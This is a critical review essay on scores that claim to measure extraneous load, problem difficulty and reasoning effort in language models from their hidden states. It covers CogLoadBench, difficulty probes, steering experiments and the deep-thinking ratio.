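The most careful of the new scores, the Extraneous Load Score, leaves out germane load. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) designed it in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* to measure only the load that comes from presentation, and they cite Cronbach and Meehl on how to test whether it does. The score should rise when a prompt presents the same problem badly and stay roughly the same when only the problem gets harder.

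They first built CogLoadBench, a set of matched prompts. Each starts from a base problem of one of three kinds:

- Arithmetic: Julia has 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, and so on, and the model has to give the number left.
- Chains: Wesalu turns into Wigaha, Wigaha into Huna, and so on for five steps, and the model has to name the first substance.
- Analogies: the model works out from examples that a code gains, say, an exclamation mark, and applies the rule to a new code.

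They then changed one of five presentation factors while keeping the target question and its answer. The table gives the average accuracy of five open models before and after the change, in per cent:

| Factor | Change | Arithmetic | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor quantity | 49 other problems surround the target (19 for analogies) | 89.3 to 75.3 | 93.3 to 78.6 | 75.5 to 38.3 |
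| Distractor similarity | The other problems resemble the target more | 87.8 to 79.7 | 93.8 to 97.8 | 52.3 to 21.0 |
| Task interference | The model must also count the word "the" | 88.3 to 82.2 | 97.2 to 94.8 | 45.0 to 40.8 |
| Discontinuity | Lines from all the problems appear in mixed order | 89.5 to 55.1 | 97.9 to 83.7 | 49.7 to 18.5 |
| Underspecification | The model must infer an element, such as who "the latter" is | 88.9 to 81.0 | 91.3 to 54.4 | 48.6 to 37.3 |

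Fourteen of the fifteen changes made the models less accurate, some drastically. The exception was similar distractors, which improved accuracy on the chains by four points. With 200 base problems per factor and standard errors of one or two points, presentation almost certainly affects these models' accuracy. The averages also hide a few surprising results. For example, Llama3.1-8B got 58.5% of the arithmetic problems right normally and 73.0% when it also had to remember three words.

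It is less clear whether all five factors are matters of presentation. In another version of task interference, the model also has to work out 34 × 26, and it is odd to call a second problem a way of presenting the first.

### Thirty features and a classifier

The Extraneous Load Score needs only one run of the model over the prompt, before it writes anything. (The deep-thinking ratio, by contrast, needs generated text.) Gupta and colleagues summarise the hidden states from that run in 30 features:

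- Five describe magnitude, the average length of the hidden states as vectors.
- Eleven describe sparsity and spread, which is whether a few large numbers dominate the hidden states and how many directions they vary in.
- Twelve describe stability, or how much the average hidden state turns and moves from one layer to the next.
- Two describe how closely the average hidden state of the context resembles that of the question.

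A small neural network turns the features into a number f, and the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−f))

which always lies between 0 and 1. For training, the low-load prompt in each matched pair has the label 0 and the high-load prompt has the label 1. Each of the five models gets its own network.

The labels come from how the researchers built the prompts, so the score avoids the circularity of germane load and can be high even when the model answers correctly. But the network also learns from them to classify a prompt as high-load where the change did no harm. For example, chains with similar distractors count as high-load even though they were easier for the models.

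To test detection, Gupta and colleagues held back a fifth of the base problems at a time and checked how well the score separated high-load from low-load prompts. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen high-load prompt scores above a randomly chosen low-load one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The averages over the five models were:

| Factor | Extraneous Load Score | Hidden-state probe | Prompt length | Entropy | Logit margin |
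|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.537 |
| Similarity | 0.924 | 0.777 | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.523 |
| Interference | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.623 | 0.583 |
| Discontinuity | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.603 |
| Underspecification | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.487 | 0.545 | 0.544 |

Entropy is high when the model spreads its next-token probabilities over many tokens, and the logit margin is the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens. Other researchers had used similar measures as signs of load. For instance, in *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used entropy and surprisal (how improbable a token was) to adjust how much of a network to run. On CogLoadBench, entropy and logit margin are barely better than chance, so they don't mainly track these five changes.

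The probe is a more informative comparison. It is a simple classifier trained separately for each factor on only the last token's hidden states, and nobody would say that it measures load. Yet it matches the Extraneous Load Score on three of the five factors. For example, the interference prompts begin with an extra block of instructions, so a classifier only has to detect that block. The score does better than the probe on similarity and, to a lesser extent, underspecification.

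Gupta and colleagues deliberately left prompt length out of the features, but some features probably still reflect it. One of the spread features estimates how many directions the hidden states vary in, which can't exceed 79 for an 80-token prompt but can be much higher for a longer one. Each of the four feature groups alone separates the quantity prompts almost perfectly. The score must measure more than length, because it also detects shuffled lines, and shuffling doesn't change the length. But CogLoadBench has no prompts padded with harmless text, so it can't show whether a prompt would be scored as badly presented just because it is long.

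Three further results are convergent evidence. When the network was trained on two kinds of problem and tested on the third, the AUC was between 0.708 and 0.805, well above chance. After training on some amounts of clutter, the network could also rank amounts that weren't in its training data. Larger differences in the score tended to go with larger drops in accuracy, and the score ranked the more harmful condition first in 70.6% of pairs.

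A second version, which Gupta and colleagues call behaviour-calibrated, raises that figure to 86.8%. They fit it directly to the drops in accuracy, so it may be more useful to a developer who wants a warning of mistakes, but using a high score to explain those mistakes would be circular.

### Harder problems in the same format

The discriminant test used 200 pairs of arithmetic problems and 100 pairs of analogies, each with an easy and a difficult version in the same format. For example, Ravi gives away 63 stickers in an easy problem and 7 boxes of 9 in the difficult version. The difficult analogies replace a visible rule with a shift along the alphabet, so that xyz becomes yza.

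Accuracy fell by 16.9 percentage points on the arithmetic and 56.6 on the analogies. The score rose by 6.1% of the average gap between low-load and high-load prompts on the arithmetic, and fell by 6.2% of that gap on the analogies. These small, opposite changes are evidence that the score doesn't simply measure how likely the model is to fail. None of the three-load proposals has comparable evidence.

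The results for single models are less clear. For Qwen3-4B, the arithmetic score rose by 16.7% of the gap. Since that gap is an average over five factors, one of which the score can barely detect, this rise might be as large as the effect of underspecification. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on the analogies fell from 4% to 0%. It already failed almost all of the easy version, so we can learn little about that model from the comparison.

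Gupta and colleagues also had to avoid a floor effect. In these control prompts f was between about −10 and −24, which makes the final score less than 0.0001 in every case, so no change in difficulty would have shown up in it. They were right to compare values of f instead. However, all the control prompts were deep in the low-load range, and the score might respond differently to difficulty in a long, shuffled prompt.

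The test also covers only increases in difficulty that don't change the format. The obvious way to make a chain harder is to give it ten steps instead of five, which adds interacting elements but also makes the prompt longer. If the Extraneous Load Score went up, it would fail to separate intrinsic load from extraneous load in the most ordinary case.

The experiment establishes a single dissociation, in which presentation changes the score but difficulty hardly affects it. A double dissociation would also require a second measure that changes with difficulty but not with presentation, perhaps one of the difficulty probes that other researchers have trained, run on the same prompts.

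### One load or five manipulations

A network trained on five kinds of bad presentation could learn what they have in common, or it could learn to recognise each of the five. Gupta and colleagues tested this by leaving one factor out of the training completely. They then added a few matched pairs from the missing factor. The AUCs were:

| Factor left out | No pairs | 4 pairs | 16 pairs | Factor included from the start |
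|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity | 0.579 | 0.755 | 0.870 | 0.933 |
| Interference | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Discontinuity | 0.754 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Underspecification | 0.470 | 0.539 | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Mean | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.930 |

Distractor quantity, which is easy to detect from almost anything, raises the mean score on unseen factors to 0.650. Without it, the mean is about 0.57. The scores for interference and underspecification were slightly below chance. The 0.650 mean may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers seem to have chosen the 30 features while looking at all five factors.

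This looks more like recognition than measurement. A spam filter trained on five kinds of scam may miss a sixth until someone gives it a few examples, so we don't say that it measures dishonesty. A thermometer can tell warm milk from cold without any examples of warm milk.

Gupta and colleagues concede that the score has not found one common direction for all five factors, but they reply that the same 30 features work for every factor and that adapting the score to a new factor takes few examples. With four pairs, its result on interference rose from 0.458 to 0.971. They also found that the factors affect the model in different ways. Extra distractors shrink the hidden states and make them less stable across layers, while a second task mostly changes how the context lines up with the question. These differences would help explain why the network needs examples of a factor before it can detect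 it.

The reply is reasonable as a defence of the tool. Someone who knows which kinds of clutter turn up in their prompts can train a detector for them with very little data. As a defence of the name it is weaker, because quick learning from a few pairs shows only that the features carry a lot of information about the text. With four pairs, the same features might learn to tell polite prompts from rude ones. It would help to train the score on a change that doesn't affect accuracy at all. If it learned that just as quickly, the speed would be no evidence about load. (They did put the prompts into JSON and Markdown, and the average AUC fell only from 0.902 to between 0.866 and 0.882. This shows that the score still works in other formats, but not whether a change of format raises it.)

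In cognitive load theory, a badly labelled diagram and a distracting story both count as extraneous load because they fill the same working memory, so a student who can cope with either may fail when a lesson has both. The equivalent test for a model would combine two factors and check whether their effects add up, or whether accuracy collapses at some common total. Gupta and colleagues generally changed one factor at a time, and they list combinations as future work. Even if the factors don't share a limit, extraneous load could still be a useful heading for several different things.

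### Contracts and scientific papers

They also tried three of the factors on real documents, using legal contracts from the CUAD collection and scientific papers from the QASPER collection. Here they scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 49 irrelevant passages to a contract question lowered the average F1 of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 26.9 points. Adding six irrelevant papers lowered it by 22.0 points.

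They left out discontinuity and underspecification because it is hard to change the order or specificity of a real document without changing how difficult the task is. For example, a contract clause that begins "subject to the foregoing" changes meaning, or loses it, when the clauses are reordered. Kalyuga had argued that teachers can't raise germane load without raising intrinsic load. Extraneous load from these two factors seems to have the same problem outside invented puzzles, since changing it also changes intrinsic load.

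Even with distractors, the boundary between extraneous and intrinsic load depends on what the user wants. If a lawyer gives a model 50 passages and asks what a clause in one of them means, the other 49 are clutter, but if she asks whether any of the 50 limits liability, they are all part of the task. The passages could be the same in both prompts, so a score for extraneous load would have to take the question into account, which only some of the 30 features do.

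Gupta and colleagues finally used the behaviour-calibrated score for steering. They found a direction in the hidden states along which the score rises, and shrank, removed or reversed each hidden state's component along it while the model read the prompt. They tested two models, two document collections and three factors, which gave 12 settings with 300 test prompts in each. Steering raised F1 by 0.42 points on average, while using a random direction lowered it by 0.03.

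The paper gives a standard error for each setting but none for the average. If the 12 results were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.13, and the gain would be clearly above zero. But the settings share models, and apparently questions, so their errors may be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 0.37, which is nearly as large as the gain. The actual value is presumably between the two. Only one setting improved by more than two standard errors (1.76 points, with a standard error of 0.71), and the random direction gained 1.33 points in that setting.

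The gain from steering is also tiny compared with the loss. Adding 49 irrelevant contract passages lowered Qwen3-14B's performance by 29.1 points, and steering recovered 0.42. Even a larger gain would not have shown that the direction represents load, because the researchers had fitted it to falls in F1. To test whether it represents load, they could have checked whether steering also lowered the original score, but they don't report this.

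### Learners and models

Cognitive load theory explains why people fail to learn, but none of these scores concerns learning in that sense. Studying a worked solution changes a student's long-term memory. Reading prompts doesn't change a language model's weights, so the schema building that germane load is supposed to produce, under either definition, has no plain counterpart while the model is answering.

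The nearest equivalent is that a model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt and use it a few lines later, as it does in the analogy problems. But the pattern is gone when the next conversation starts. Zhang more plausibly places expertise in fine-tuning, which changes the weights. By that reasoning, germane load would occur during training, but all of these scores measure a finished model.

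The theory also defines a good lesson by what students can do later, whereas researchers judge a prompt by whether the model gets the current answer right. People can perform a task well without learning to do it themselves, as with the driver and the satnav. "Extraneous", which originally meant useless for learning, can only mean bad for performance when applied to a model.

Working memory is the other weak point. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) compares it to a model's context window, the text that the model can use at one time, but describes the window's capacity as limited only by computing power. A reader may forget an angle while looking from a diagram to its caption, whereas a model can look up any token in the window again. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that load in a model would have to be a computational limit rather than a biological one. Gupta and colleagues took their five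 factors from research on people but haven't yet tested people on the same prompts, and they say they don't assume that people and models share a mechanism.

Language models have real limits that load might use up. Attention is one, because its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a relevant token gets 20 times the weight of each irrelevant token. With 10 irrelevant tokens, it receives 20/30 of the attention, or 67%, and with 1,000 it receives 20/1,020, or about 2%. So clutter does use up attention. Distractors similar to the relevant text should use up more per token than unrelated text does, if the model gives them more weight. But a model computes attention many times in parallel in every layer, and some of those computations may give clutter almost no weight, so we can't work out from this arithmetic how much clutter the model as a whole can handle. None of the 30 features in the Extraneous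 Load Score uses attention weights, and nobody has yet checked whether the score rises as the relevant text's share of attention falls.

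## Difficulty: whose difficulty a probe reads

A difficulty score doesn't need a theory of limited capacity in the way a load score does, and researchers can check it against records of who solved which problems. But people use the word "difficulty" for at least three things:

- a property of the task, such as how many steps a solution needs
- how often some population of solvers fails
- the chance that one particular solver, such as a given model, fails

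These usually go together, but not always. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes many steps, and most people would make a mistake, yet a model with a calculator will almost never get it wrong.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) treats difficulty as a property of the task and predicts it from plain-language explanations. Most of these explanations concern the operations a solver must carry out and the information they must keep in mind, rather than the length of the question. One example is whether the solver has to work out a rate instead of applying a given one. This approach is close to element interactivity and has the same limitation, since a solver who already knows the rate doesn't have to work it out.

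### The item response formula

Test designers usually estimate difficulty from how a population of solvers did. In item response theory, each solver has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

If a problem has b = 1, a student with θ = 2 has a 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, chance of solving it, and a student with θ = −1 has a 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12, chance. The problem is fairly easy for the first student and very hard for the second, just as intrinsic load depends on expertise. The predictions depend only on the difference θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. We therefore can't interpret a value of b until we know which solvers were used to set the scale.

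The formula also works only if everyone finds the same problems hard. If one problem has b = 0 and another has b = 2, a student with θ = 1 solves them with chances of 0.73 and 0.27, and every other student is also more likely to solve the first. A model that does better on the problem students find harder doesn't fit this scale and needs its own values of b.

Much of the work on difficulty probes takes its labels from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024). For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and some harder contests, *Easy2Hard-Bench* uses the percentage of students who solved each one. For GSM8K, it uses the results of thousands of language models. It fits formulas like the one above, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and rescales the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in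 five minutes got 0.134, and one about a 16 × 16 table of integers got 0.784.

### Sixty models and two kinds of label

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on these labels for 60 models. They sampled 500 problems from each set and recorded hidden states in every layer at the last few tokens of the prompt. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts new problems in the same order as the labels and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

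| Problems | Whose results set the labels | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | Students | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Codeforces programming contests | Human contestants | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The worst model on the mathematics contests has only half a billion parameters and can probably solve few of the harder problems. A probe on its hidden states still reaches a correlation of 0.82, so the probe can't be relying on whether the model can solve them. A person who can't solve olympiad problems can often recognise one on sight. Larger models helped only slightly. On Lugoloobi and Russell's fitted curve, ten times as many parameters would shrink the gap to a perfect correlation by about 10% on the contests and less than 5% on GSM8K.

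They concluded that models encode what people find difficult but struggle to predict what other models find difficult. The comparison can't establish this, because the human labels and the model labels are for different problems. GSM8K consists of school word problems, whereas the contest problems range from fairly simple arithmetic to questions that most mathematics students couldn't solve. Problems are easier to rank when their difficulty varies widely, just as bathroom scales accurate to a kilogram can rank a mouse, a dog and a horse by weight but can't reliably rank newborn babies. To separate the two explanations, researchers need student labels and model labels for the same problems.

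The same confusion affects their results on reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers on practice problems. Lugoloobi and Russell followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 64.7% to 76.2%, and trained new probes after every step. The probes for student difficulty held steady or improved, while those for GSM8K's model-based difficulty got worse in many layers, in some cases by half. Even after adjustment for the number of training steps, the model tended to be more accurate when the student-difficulty probe was better and less accurate when the GSM8K probe was better.

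Lugoloobi and Russell took this as a sign that training amplifies human difficulty and that labels from models become misaligned as a model improves. But the model was trained on the MATH dataset, which contains many contest problems, including a few that are also in the contest set used for the probes. This training may have improved its representation of contest mathematics and weakened its representation of school word problems, regardless of whether humans or models supplied the labels. The results also come from a single training run, and a model changes little from one step to the next, so the statistical tests probably overstate the amount of independent evidence.

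### The same problems with both labels

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made the missing comparison for the contest problems. They had each model attempt every problem several times and used its success rate as a second label. They then trained one probe to predict student difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate, before it had written any of its answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons. The rank correlations were:

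| Label and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Student difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Student difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
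| Own success, word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The source of the labels clearly matters even when the problems stay the same. A model's hidden states predict student difficulty better than they predict the model's own success. But so does a weighted count of the words in the problem, which uses no language model. Hidden states improve on the word-count correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 for student difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success. These gains aren't strictly comparable, since it may be harder to improve on the word-count correlation of 0.72 for student difficulty than on the 0.47 for the model's success. Still, the high correlations for student difficulty depend heavily on vocabulary.

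Label noise explains part of the gap. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for an estimate from 50 attempts and 18 for one from five. GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts per problem, so its labels are noisier. The Qwen models made 50, so noise is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 0.64 and 0.87.

The drop in GPT-OSS-20B's scores from 0.58 to 0.40 may be partly a ceiling effect rather than a loss of information about the model's chances of success. The model's accuracy on these problems, scored by the most common of five answers, rose from 60% on the low setting to 84% on the high one. As more problems reach five successes out of five, more of them tie for easiest, leaving fewer that a probe can rank by difficulty.

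The two probes seem to measure different things. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, the correlation between its predicted success and student difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Predicted success was also the better guide to which problems the model failed. Some advantage is expected, because Lugoloobi and colleagues trained that probe on the model's successes and failures.

Such a probe can be very useful for sending each problem to a suitable model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this on the MATH dataset and came close to the accuracy of their most expensive option at roughly 70% lower cost. But using the probe to explain the model's failures is close to circular, because the probe learned from those failures. Student difficulty avoids this circularity, since students can find a problem hard even if the model always solves it.

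### Another model's hidden states

If a probe reads something specific to one model, that model's hidden states should predict its success better than another model's hidden states do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of similar size. For example, one probe used Llama's hidden states to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, and another made the same prediction about Llama from Gemma's hidden states as Gemma read the question. On ordinary test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage.

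The models also tended to succeed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so knowing Gemma's chances is nearly as good as knowing Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now did better in all nine comparisons, although they closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. They still had no advantage in mathematics.

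This second test puts the borrowed hidden states at a disadvantage. Llama is wrong on every question in it that Gemma gets right, so information about Gemma's own chances of being right, which helped the probe in training, now makes its predictions worse. The test may therefore exaggerate the advantage of a model's own hidden states on factual questions. But it makes the mathematics result more convincing, because the borrowed hidden states did equally well there despite this disadvantage.

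Together, the two studies suggest that a probe for a model's own success in mathematics may measure how difficult a problem is for language models of roughly that kind, rather than for students or for that one model. This is only a guess, because the studies used mostly different models and problems. Researchers could test it by predicting GPT-OSS-20B's success on the contest problems from Qwen's hidden states.

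Comparing several answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, using hidden states from early in each answer. On 73 pairs of answers, a probe on these states predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.740, while a baseline using token probabilities and question features chose correctly 52% of the time, close to chance. Since both answers in a pair were to the same question, the probe must have picked up something about the individual attempt. Across different questions, hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUC of a similar baseline, and the result was officially unresolved.

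### Words, topics and contests

A probe could be detecting which contest a problem comes from rather than how difficult it is. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of problems from three contests, and every problem in the second is harder than every problem in the first and easier than every problem in the third. A probe that identified only the contest would reach a rank correlation with difficulty of √(1 − 1/3²), or 0.94. Real contests overlap in difficulty, so the actual figure would be lower, but it could still be high. Calculating the correlation within a single contest would test for this. The baselines of Lugoloobi and colleagues covered words and length but not the contest.

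Topic is a related problem. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty levels that they describe as human ratings. They then calculated how much of the correlation remained after they had statistically removed the influence of topic, prompt length and the entropy of the model's first predicted token:

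| Model | Correlation with difficulty | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Lee and colleagues point out that every probe kept a positive correlation, but for Qwen it is close to zero. However, the controls may have removed some real difficulty, because some topics are harder than others and a model may be uncertain about its first token because the problem is hard. Lee and colleagues also tried the same probes on MATH problems. The correlations were weaker, between 0.25 and 0.47, but they were about the same within each subject as across all subjects, so broad topic can't explain them.

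Wording raises the same dilemma, because removing everything that varies with it would also remove part of what makes a question hard. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the language of a mathematics question affects how well pupils do, even after allowing for the mathematics. A safer test would use matched problems, like the easy and difficult sticker problems that Gupta and colleagues used for the Extraneous Load Score, and check whether the probe's reading is higher for the difficult version.

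Length is easier to control for. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict whether a four-billion-parameter model would solve each of 444 programming tasks at the first attempt. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Di Cicco then removed the part of each hidden-state value that length predicted linearly, and the AUC fell only to 0.842, so the probe was using much more than length. But the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe could do well by detecting the tier from a task's subject or style. Testing the probe within each tier would help to rule this out.

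Hidden states can have only a small advantage over a strong baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that they improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt. They had a larger advantage, 7.4 points over word features, in predicting whether the model would refuse a question or make up an answer. That seems reasonable, because the model itself produces the refusal, whereas whether an answer is correct depends partly on facts outside the model.

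Choosing the best layer can also make a probe look better than it is. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published probe meant to predict whether a correct answer would survive changes to the problem. The probe's reported accuracy was 58.4%, but the average over layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%. A related control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the best result with shuffled labels is nearly as good, the original result is probably a product of the search.

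### Information that a model has and information that it uses

Even when a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information the probe detects. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes a method that estimates difficulty from hidden states before the model writes anything, and shows that the estimate can make adaptive reasoning more efficient. But the software around the model uses the estimate, so the gain in efficiency doesn't show that the model was already using the information.

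Steering is a more direct test. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along their probe's difficulty direction. Pushing towards "easier" made answers shorter and more accurate at every level of predicted difficulty. The model also wrote more Python code and repeated itself less. On one problem, it normally repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of space, but with the strongest push towards "easier" it wrote code and found the correct answer, 64. Pushing towards "harder" generally made answers longer and less accurate, although a small push helped on hard problems.

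The direction evidently affects the model's behaviour, but perhaps not by changing how difficult the problem seems. It may mainly make the model write code or stop it from getting stuck in a loop. Lugoloobi and Russell don't report a comparison with random directions of the same size. It also isn't obvious what a difficulty direction should do. If pushing towards "harder" had improved accuracy, someone could have explained that as the model taking more care. A prediction made before the experiment would have ruled out one of these explanations.

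Lee and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified four heads that responded more to easy problems and four that responded more to hard ones. Weakening the easy-problem heads and strengthening the hard-problem heads raised the probe's average reading for level 5 problems from 5.0 to 6.3, and the opposite change lowered it to 3.2. But they had chosen the heads for their effect on this probe, so the result was nearly guaranteed.

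They also ran a better test, with separate data for choosing the heads and a new probe for measuring the effect. The changes in its reading when they tried to make problems seem easier were:

| Heads changed | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for difficulty | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Matched for strength of activation | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |

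In DeepSeek and Llama, the selected heads lowered the reading the most, but in Qwen, random heads lowered it nearly three times as much as the selected ones. The selected heads did worse when Lee and colleagues tried to make problems seem harder. In Qwen the reading moved slightly in the wrong direction, in Llama it barely moved, and in DeepSeek the matched heads had more than twice the effect of the selected ones. The effects on behaviour are also hard to interpret, because Qwen's answers got shorter both when one experiment made problems seem harder and when another made them seem easier.

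Ishraq and colleagues defined difficulty by how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote for each of 497 olympiad problems, and trained probes on four models to predict the logarithm of that number. The probes worked well on new problems, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the probes' readings. The four probes also agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence that the models share a representation of difficulty, because all four probes were trained on the same labels.

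If Qwen used this information to decide how long to reason, pushing its hidden states along the probe's direction should have changed the length of its reasoning. Ishraq and colleagues tried this on 60 problems at one layer. The push changed the probe's reading in later layers by the equivalent of about 20% more or fewer tokens. A random push of the same size hardly changed it. If the length had followed the reading, the reasoning would have been about 30% to 45% longer with the upward push than with the downward one. The actual difference was about 0.1%, with a confidence interval from 9% shorter to 12% longer.

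The information was present and the push altered it, but the length of the reasoning didn't change. This doesn't prove that the model never uses the information, because the probe seems to draw on 20 to 50 directions and Ishraq and colleagues pushed along only one, in one model and by one amount. They also mention that Sheng and colleagues had earlier found a direction that did change reasoning length. A useful next test would be to push along all of the probe's directions together and see whether the length changes.

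## Effort: computation spent, and scores that claim to measure it

The steering experiment by Ishraq and colleagues suggests that a model can register difficulty without working any harder, so effort needs a measure of its own. Researchers use the word for at least three things:

- the computation that a model used to produce an answer
- the part of that computation that mattered to the answer
- a setting, often called "reasoning effort", that a user chooses before the model starts

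Reasoning models can spend computation that does little to improve their answers. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way of training them to stop once they have reached a solution. Three models trained this way wrote 72% to 78% as many thinking tokens as the originals, and two of them became more accurate, so roughly a quarter of the original thinking apparently mattered little. Raising a model's effort setting can also add a lot of computation for little benefit. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), moving GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh" on a set of graduate-level science questions raised reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%, and higher settings generally brought only small gains in accuracy.

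Computation that mattered is the closest equivalent of germane resources in cognitive load theory, which are the working memory a learner devotes to the material. It is also the hardest of the three to measure.

### The cost of one token

A student can spend ten minutes on one line of a proof and two seconds on the next, but a standard language model can't vary how much computation it uses from token to token. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that a 28-layer model runs all 28 layers for every token, so the word "the" in a stock phrase takes as much computation as the last digit of a calculation.

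The main exception is attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of roughly 16 billion operations. Attention adds about 4 × 32 × 4,096, or 524,000, operations for every earlier token. After 1,000 tokens, this adds only half a billion operations, but after 30,000 it adds nearly 16 billion, which doubles the computation needed for each new token.

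Two tokens at the same position still take the same amount of computation, however hard it was to choose between the alternatives. This is true even of most models that run only some of their parameters at a time. For example, GPT-OSS-20B always selects 4 of its 32 "experts" (blocks of parameters) for each token.

For a given model and prompt, the number of tokens in an answer shows how much computation went into it. If a score gives different values to two answers of the same length, it must be measuring something other than the computation used.

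### How the deep-thinking ratio works

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, proposed such a score in February 2026. They call the deep-thinking ratio a "direct measure of inference-time thinking effort". Their idea is that a token took little thinking if the model's prediction settled in the early layers, and more if later layers kept revising it. The calculation has five steps:

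1. For each generated token, apply the model's last step to the hidden state after every layer to get next-token probabilities. Researchers call this the logit lens.
2. Measure how far each layer's probabilities p are from the final layer's probabilities q. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2, where H is entropy. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common.
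3. Find the first layer at which the distance is 0.5 or less. This is where the token settles.
4. Count the token as deep-thinking if it settles in the last layers, starting from 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of tokens in the answer.

In a model with ten layers, 0.85 × 10 is 8.5, so a token has to settle at layer 9 or 10 to count. Here are invented distances for five tokens:

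| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
| = | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 9 |
| so | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 10 |

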